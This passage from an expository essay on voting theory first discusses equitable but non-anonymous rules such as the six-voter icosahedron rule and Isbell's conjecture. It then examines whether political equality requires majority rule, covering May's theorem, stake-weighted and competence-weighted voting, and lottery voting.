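Member 6 wins together with any two neighbours. Without member 6, two neighbours win together with the person sitting opposite them. Every member belongs to five winning triples and has a 5/16 chance of being decisive. With a casting vote, the chance is 5/8 for the member who holds it and 1/4 for each of the others.

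Member 6 looks special only because of how we drew the circle. Loeb (2017), in *A New Proof of Monjardet's Median Theorem*, describes the rule using an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Each voter owns a pair of opposite corners, and a coalition wins if it owns all the corners of some face. Opposite faces have the same owners, which leaves ten triples. For any two voters, some rotation of the solid carries one voter's corners to the other's, so the rule is equitable. One such rotation sends 1 to 2, 2 to 6 and 6 to 1, while 4 goes to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 4. It carries 236 to 156, for example, and every other triple to a triple on the list.

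The board can extend the rule to votes with abstentions by treating the ten triples as overriding coalitions and using simple majority when none of them decides the vote. The extended rule satisfies neutrality and positive responsiveness, and it never ties when all six members vote.

No weights can reproduce the rule. Each of the ten triples would need more than half the total weight, so their weights would have to add up to more than five times the total. But each member belongs to exactly five of the triples, so their weights add up to exactly five times the total. The same calculation rules out weights for every even electorate in which each member belongs to the same number of winning coalitions containing half the members.

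### From equal influence to anonymity

Anonymity implies equal roles, equal roles imply equal coalition counts, and equal counts imply equal influence by both measures. None of these implications can be reversed. For each kind of equality, the table shows which electorates with an even number of voters allow it and gives a no-tie rule that has it but lacks the next stronger kind.

| What is equal | Even electorates that allow it | A rule that goes no further |
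|---|---|---|
| Decisive chance | All but 2, 4 and 8 | Meyerowitz's rule for 16 voters |
| Coalition counts | All but the powers of 2 | A rule for nine voters, below |
| Roles | Up to 38, all but 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 | The ten triples for six voters |
| Everything (anonymity) | None | |

For the nine-voter rule, Dhar and colleagues let nine groups of four override the majority:

1234, 4569, 3789, 1457, 2568, 3679, 1259, 2678, 1348.

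Any two of these groups overlap, and each voter belongs to four of them, but voters 1 and 2 have different roles. Among the four groups containing voter 1, only one pair, 1259 and 1348, has no other voter in common, whereas three pairs of the groups containing voter 2 share only voter 2. A symmetry that carried voter 1 to voter 2 would preserve the number of such pairs, so there is no such symmetry.

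Bhatnagar (2019), in *Voting Rules That Are Unbiased But Not Transitive-Symmetric*, gives a more extreme example with 11 voters. Each voter has four contacts, and any two voters are either in contact or share a contact. When a voter and their four contacts agree, they beat the other six. Everyone belongs to five of these groups, so the coalition counts are equal, but the rule's only symmetry is the one that leaves every voter in place. Bhatnagar proves that rules with equal counts and unequal roles exist for every sufficiently large odd electorate.

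Equal counts still imply that a winning coalition needs at least √n members. The earlier proof of this bound used symmetries, but Bhatnagar's does not. Suppose there are M smallest winning coalitions, each with w members. Because the counts are equal, each voter belongs to Mw/n of them. The w members of any one coalition therefore belong to at most w × Mw/n coalitions in total. All M coalitions must overlap that one, so Mw²/n is at least M, which means w is at least √n.

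I would not read too much into the gap between equal counts and equal roles.

A voter who cares only about how often their own ballot changes the result has no reason to object to either rule. The difference matters to voters who also care which other people they depend on.

### Isbell's conjecture

Nobody has a complete list of the even electorate sizes for which a no-tie rule can give all voters equal roles. Isbell found a test based on a rule's symmetries, which are the reshufflings of voters that never change the outcome. Any reshuffling moves voters around in loops. Suppose a rule has a symmetry in which every loop has even length, and let the voters around each loop vote alternately for x and y. The symmetry then swaps the x and y ballots. The outcome must stay the same because the reshuffling is a symmetry, but it must also change because the rule is neutral. Only a tie satisfies both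 requirements, so a neutral no-tie rule cannot have such a symmetry.

Conversely, a no-tie rule with equal roles exists if a collection of reshufflings can carry any voter to any other, includes every combination of its members, and has no member whose loops are all of even length. The larger side wins. For even splits, we sort the half-size groups into families that the reshufflings carry into one another. No family contains both a group and its complement, so we can choose one family from each opposing pair to win. The icosahedron's 60 rotations meet these conditions because each one either leaves some voter in place or moves the six voters in two loops of three.

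*Smallest cyclically covering subspaces of F_qⁿ, and lower bounds in Isbell's conjecture* (Cameron, Ellis and Raynaud, 2018) gives a construction whose simplest case covers every electorate that is twice an odd number above 1. Suppose ten voters sit around a table as five couples. The permitted reshufflings turn the table and swap the partners in an even number of couples. Because five is odd, they can never swap the partners in every couple. Adding a turn doesn't make this possible, because it moves the couples in loops that each contain an odd number of couples. A more elaborate version covers electorates of four times any odd number above 3, such as 20 and 28.

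Further doublings of the number of voters seem to make equal roles harder to achieve. Any number of voters can be written as 2ᵃ × b, with b odd. Isbell conjectured in 1960 that for each b, once a is large enough, no rule without ties gives voters equal roles. For b = 1, the quarter count already implies that no even number of voters works. For b = 3, Cameron, Frankl and Kantor proved in 1989 that six voters can have equal roles but 12, 24 and all later doublings cannot. Equal coalition counts are still possible with 12 voters.

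Cameron and colleagues also show that the limit depends on b. With b = 15, a rule exists for 8 × 15 = 120 voters. For any number of doublings, a rule exists when b = 2ᵈ − 1 and d is large enough.

Harper (2026), in *Permutation groups, derangements and connections*, reports that the conjecture remains open. Halpenny proved it in 1991 for rules whose symmetries preserve no division of the voters into equal blocks, such as districts or couples. Harper lists complete proofs only for b = 1 and b = 3. For b = 5, the constructions give rules for 10 and 20 voters, but the results Harper lists do not settle the case of 40 voters.

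## Does treating voters as equals require majority rule?

Voters can have equal roles even under a rule that lets three of them beat four. Many political theorists nevertheless believe that treating a group's members as equals requires majority rule, and May's theorem seems to prove this.

### The argument from May

The argument has three premises.

1. A group that treats its voters as equals must use an anonymous rule, because otherwise some people's votes count for more than others'.
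2. It must also use a neutral rule, because a rule that favours an option favours the people who want it.
3. Every changed vote should count, at least enough to break a tie.

By May's theorem, simple majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets these demands, so equality requires majority rule.

The political scientist Robert Dahl linked political equality and majority rule throughout his career. According to Krouse's *Polyarchy & Participation* (1982), Dahl's *Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) drew three marks of democracy from populist theory: popular sovereignty, political equality and majority rule. About fifty years later, Dahl wrote that majority rule "is justified only as a means of achieving political equality" (quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl*, 2019). He also listed voting equality among the criteria of democracy, and *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*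 identifies that criterion with anonymity.

*Political Equality* (Christiano 1990) defends both anonymity and neutrality as conditions of equality. Anonymity is easy to defend, but one objection to neutrality is that it protects options rather than people, since anyone may turn out to like the status quo. Christiano replies that people make proposals as well as vote, and a rule biased against new proposals puts the people who make them at a disadvantage.

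One critic is Risse (2004), in *Arguing for Majority Rule*. According to Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Risse examines six arguments for majority rule, including May's theorem, and finds none decisive. Saunders adds that the theorem can only be one step in an argument, because one must still show that equality requires May's conditions. May himself allowed that a group might give up neutrality to entrench constitutional rights, and a group might give up positive responsiveness because a lead of one vote in millions is weak evidence of what people want. But anonymity is the only condition that compares voters with one another, so the argument from equality depends mostly on it.

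### Equal votes or equal roles

Dahl and Charles Lindblom claimed that if a minority prevails over a majority, its votes must have greater weight. The line rule for seven voters is a counterexample, because voters 1, 2 and 4 can beat the other four even though all seven voters have the same role. Saunders defines political equality as equal influence, or an equal chance of influence, over the group's decisions. The line rule seems to meet that definition, so anonymity requires more than equality in this sense.

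A defender of anonymity can reply that voters should be treated equally in each vote, not only across all the votes that might occur. When three voters defeat four under the line rule, the four can ask why their votes counted for less. They lost because of where they sat, which has nothing to do with the question they voted on, whereas a side that loses under majority rule loses because fewer people shared its preference.

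This is a good reply to the line rule, whose seats have no meaning. It is a weaker reply to district rules, because districts may have interests of their own, and a group could then reasonably want an option to win support in more than one place. The disagreement is about whether equality concerns people's positions under a rule or the ballots they cast on a given day, and May's theorem can't settle it.

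### Deals, seats and capture

Some reasons for requiring anonymity concern abuse more than equality. Kivinen and Tumennasan (2021), in *Robust group strategy-proofness*, extend strategy-proofness from single voters to groups whose members must act before they know everyone's preferences. Kivinen (2023), in *On the manipulability of equitable voting rules*, applies this group version to votes between two options and allows group members to hold different beliefs about the other voters.

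The district election with nine voters shows how such a group might profit. Ann, in the first district, wants x, and Carl, in the third, wants y. Ann believes that her two neighbours will vote for x, Carl's neighbours will split, and the second district will choose y. Carl believes that his two neighbours will vote for y, Ann's will split, and the second district will choose x. Each therefore thinks that their own vote won't affect the result and that the other's will decide it. If Ann agrees to vote for y and Carl for x, Ann expects x to win and Carl expects y to win. Both therefore have a reason to agree, although they can't both be right.

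Under an anonymous rule, the deal only swaps two ballots, so the outcome stays the same. If the rule is also monotone and everybody votes, larger groups can't do any better. Their false ballots either leave the totals unchanged or move them towards one option, in which case some of the people who lied wanted the other.

Kivinen proves a strong converse for rules that satisfy pairwise equity. This condition is related to the equity condition, which requires that certain reshufflings of the voters leave the outcome unchanged. Under mild further conditions, a rule that satisfies pairwise equity resists deals between two people exactly when it is anonymous, and the same holds for deals among three.

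This favours anonymous rules, but it doesn't show that other rules treat people unequally. Bartholdi and colleagues regard manipulability as separate from equity, which seems right here, since Ann and Carl's deal gives neither of them a better role than anyone else. A secret ballot also makes the deal hard to enforce, because neither can check how the other voted.

A more serious worry is who assigns the seats. Suppose four of the nine voters want y. If they draw lots for their seats, they win with probability 27/126, or about 21 per cent. But an organiser who knows what everybody wants can seat them so that they win every time, which is what gerrymandering does on a larger scale. Under majority rule, the organiser can't do this, because seats don't affect the result. A group can reduce the danger by assigning the seats before it knows which questions it will vote on, although opinions in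 real districts are often predictable for years.

Small winning coalitions may also be easier to bribe or threaten. With 140 million voters, the theoretical minimum for a winning coalition under an equitable rule is about 12,000 people, fewer than one in 10,000, whereas a majority takes just over 70 million.

How hard a coalition is to assemble depends on more than its size. In the 100-by-100 square of committees, a cross overrides the majority only if all 199 of its members agree. If each bribed member keeps the bargain with probability 0.99, all 199 keep it only about 14 per cent of the time. Otherwise the majority decides, and the bribed votes count as ordinary votes. But a row might be a university department whose members meet every week and want the same things, so the coalition may be half assembled before anyone offers a bribe. Whether an equitable rule is easy to capture depends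 on who holds which seats, which √n doesn't measure.

### How many people get their way

Another defence of majority rule doesn't use May's conditions. *A Re-Interpretation of the Normative Foundations of Majority Rule* (2019) calls it the Rae–Taylor theorem and lists it as the utilitarian one of four standard defences. Majority rule chooses the option that more voters want in every profile, so no rule gives voters a higher average chance of being on the winning side, whatever the probabilities of the profiles.

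Hyland, in *Majority rule*, reaches a similar conclusion from Dahl's principle of equal intrinsic worth. If everyone is equally entitled to have their interests satisfied, and a group can't satisfy everyone, it should choose the option that satisfies more people.

By departing from majority rule, the partnership agreement lowers the partners' average from 22 winning profiles out of 32 to 21.6, because the founders gain less in total than the other three partners lose.

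If a rule gives everyone the same influence, any disadvantage it has falls on everyone. With seven voters, each person is on the winning side in 42 of 64 cases under majority rule and in 41 under the line rule. Every voter who expects the others to flip coins would therefore choose majority rule, whichever seat they were going to get.

This also supports the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's claim, reported in Novak's *Majority Rule* (2014), that no principle can give one person's views more weight than majority rule does without giving them more weight than somebody else's. Novak traces the claim to May's theorem, but May's conditions don't measure influence. The Rae–Taylor theorem supports it better. Suppose the number of voters is odd, everyone votes by coin flip, and a monotone rule never ties. A voter whose vote is decisive with probability d always wins when decisive and wins half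 the time otherwise, so they are on the winning side with probability 1/2 + d/2. A rule that gave everyone the same influence, and more of it than majority rule does, would therefore also raise the average chance of winning, which the theorem rules out.

Defenders of other equitable rules can answer that the loss is often small. In the square of 25 professors, the override contradicts the majority in only about one profile in a thousand, and the university may accept this in exchange for a rule that protects departments.

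A deeper objection is that the theorem counts every win equally, however much it matters to the winner. Christiano adapts an example from Brian Barry in which five people share a railway compartment. Ann and Bailey want no smoking and want the radio on. Carl wants to smoke and wants the radio off. Dora and Ed want neither smoking nor the radio. Separate majority votes ban smoking by four to one and the radio by three to two.

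But Ann and Bailey care more about the radio than about smoke, and Carl cares more about smoking than about quiet. All three would rather have both smoking and the radio than neither, so a majority prefers the opposite of what the majority chose on each issue. Counting wins on the separate issues is misleading. The bans produce seven wins out of ten and the opposite package only three, but Ann, Bailey and Carl each get one win either way, and they prefer the win they get from the package.

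Christiano concludes that equal votes on separate issues can't guarantee political equality, because equality should concern people's lives as a whole. A single vote on every issue that will ever arise would avoid this problem, but it would be impossible to hold.

### Unequal stakes

If a decision affects some people more than others, giving everyone an equal vote may not treat them as equals. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), propose that power should be proportional to stakes, meaning how much the decision affects a person's interests, not how strongly the person feels about it.

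They argue that familiar practices follow this principle. Ann chooses the colour of her walls because nobody else has much at stake, and a town decides about its own streets without consulting the rest of the country. In general elections, where citizens' stakes are roughly comparable, the principle supports equal votes. Where stakes are plainly unequal, they think equal power disrespects the people overruled by a majority with less at stake.

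Their main formal result concerns weighted voting, in which each voter's weight on a pair of options equals the difference the choice between them makes to that voter's interests. The case of three voters with Condorcet's cyclic preferences illustrates this.

| | Option a | Option b | Option c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1's interests | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Voter 2's interests | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Voter 3's interests | 2 | 0 | 3 |
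| Total | 11 | 8 | 4 |

If each of the three voters has one vote, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one. Voters 2 and 3 can therefore impose c over a, although each gains only 1 and voter 1 loses 9. If each vote is instead weighted by how much the voter stands to gain or lose, a beats b by 5 to 2, b beats c by 7 to 3 and a beats c by 9 to 2. The weighted margin between two options always equals the difference between their total benefits to the voters, so the weighted results can't form a cycle. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem also allows a group to give extra weight to the interests of people who are badly off.

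For any given pair of options, this rule is neutral, because a voter has the same weight whichever side they take. It is also positively responsive if everyone has something at stake. It therefore violates only one of May's conditions, anonymity, and the justification offered for this is equal respect.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a group which knew the stakes so exactly could still need a vote to find the best option, because stakes show how much a decision matters to someone but not which option is better for them. A town may know that a new road affects the people who live beside it more than anyone else, and still not know whether they want it.

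The objection that stakes are difficult to measure is harder to answer. Everyone has a reason to exaggerate their own stakes, and whoever sets the weights may decide the result before anyone votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer the principle as a guideline, not an exact formula. Equal votes can also reflect intensity to some extent, because people who care little can stay at home. If 60 people with little at stake oppose 40 with a great deal, the 40 win when more than a third of the 60 abstain. But people also stay at home because they are ill, busy or discouraged, so turnout is a poor measure of stakes.

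### Unequal competence

When a group is looking for a correct answer, it may want to give more weight to the members who are more often right. In Condorcet's jury model, a vote from someone who is right with probability p multiplies the odds that their chosen option is correct by p/(1 − p). Multiplying odds corresponds to adding their logarithms, so the best rule weights each voter's vote by log(p/(1 − p)). This assumes that voters judge independently, that both options are equally likely to be right beforehand, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

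Suppose one member of a committee is right 90 per cent of the time and five others are right 60 per cent of the time. The expert's weight is log 9, or about 2.20. Each of the others has a weight of log 1.5, or about 0.41, for a total of about 2.03. The expert outweighs the other five combined, so the best rule is a dictatorship by the expert, which is right 90 per cent of the time. Majority rule, with a coin toss for ties, is right only about 77 per cent of the time.

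Differences in competence don't always justify unequal votes. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* (1986) sets out exactly when the best weights give the same results as simple majority rule. For example, if three voters are right 80, 70 and 70 per cent of the time, the best weights give the two weaker voters more combined weight than the strongest, so majority rule is optimal.

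Misjudging competence can also cancel the benefit. If the committee's expert is actually right only 70 per cent of the time, so is the dictatorship, while majority rule is right 71 per cent of the time.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject extra votes for competence in ordinary politics, although they accept giving more votes to people with more at stake. They argue that technical knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests, and that experts can use what they know to persuade voters before the ballot. An official ranking of people by moral competence would also humiliate those near the bottom. They would therefore set a threshold of competence, as a voting age does, and treat everyone above it as equally competent. They allow that extra votes for knowledge may be acceptable when all voters want the same thing and differ only in what they know, as a panel of doctors might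 when choosing a diagnosis.

### Permanent minorities and lotteries

Weights help a minority that has more at stake than the majority, but not one that is simply outnumbered on every question. Saunders imagines nine people, five of whom always vote together. The other four have one vote each, but their votes never make any difference.

Equitable rules can also leave one bloc losing every vote. If two blocs always oppose each other, every vote produces either the same profile or its reverse, so under a neutral rule the bloc that wins once wins every time. If nine people split five to four and vote in three districts, the four may always win, and then the five have the complaint. Only a tie, or a procedure that uses chance or takes earlier decisions into account, can prevent this.

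Saunders's alternative is lottery voting, in which everyone votes and one ballot drawn at random decides the outcome. Each of the nine people has a 1/9 chance of deciding it, however the others vote, so the four have a 4/9 chance of getting their way.

Suppose three quarters of a town care only about cost and one quarter care only about beauty, and the town has four decisions to make. Majority rule gives all four to the larger group. Tossing a coin each time would give each group two on average, which seems too generous to the smaller one. Under lottery voting, the larger group wins three on average and the smaller group one, although the smaller group still loses all four with probability (3/4)⁴, or about 32 per cent.

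A defender of majority rule can say that it lets the most people live under decisions they chose. If five people oppose three on eight decisions, majority rule produces 40 individual wins, whereas letting the five decide five times and the three decide three times produces 34. Saunders replies that all 40 wins go to the same five people, while the 34 include some for everyone. Saunders (2006) had earlier argued that followers of John Rawls should reject majority rule for the same reason they reject utilitarianism.

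May's theorem considers only rules that give each profile a definite outcome, so it excludes lottery voting by assumption. Saunders points out that lottery voting keeps much of what makes May's conditions attractive. Exchanging ballots between voters leaves the chances unchanged, reversing every ballot reverses them, and an extra vote for an option always improves its chance of winning. However, lottery voting doesn't guarantee that an extra vote turns a tie into an outright win.

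Other procedures have the same properties. A group could make the options' chances proportional to the squares of their votes, so that an option with three votes against two would win with probability 9/13, or about 69 per cent, instead of 60 per cent under lottery voting. Higher powers come closer to majority rule. So if a group is willing to use chance, treating voters and options equally still leaves it a range of procedures, and it needs a further reason to choose majority rule.

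The Rae–Taylor theorem provides a reason to prefer majority rule to lottery voting, since lottery voting satisfies fewer people. When opinion divides 75 to 25, majority rule satisfies 75 per cent of voters and lottery voting 62.5 per cent on average. Lottery voting also gives extremists a chance of winning. Saunders suggests letting courts strike down unjust policies and requiring an option to have at least 10 per cent of the votes before it can win, but both measures limit the equality the lottery was meant to provide. A group that loses might also demand a new draw at once. Saunders would let voters decide, in the same ballot, how long the result should stand, which gives them a reason to choose a period they could bear if they lost.

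Another objection, which Saunders credits to Clare Chambers, is that people who have a chance of getting everything they want have less reason to compromise. Heitzig and colleagues try to meet this objection in *Fair Group Decisions via Non-Deterministic Proportional Consensus* (2024) with two methods that give minorities a proportionate share of power through chance but also reward agreement. In one, an automatic procedure bargains over lotteries on the voters' behalf. In the other, voters promise to approve a compromise if others do too.

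Saunders accepts that majority rule may well be better than a lottery where people who lose one vote often win the next, so that each person can expect to be in the majority more often than not. The case for a lottery is strongest where the same people know before every vote that they will lose, and where neither option is too bad to risk.
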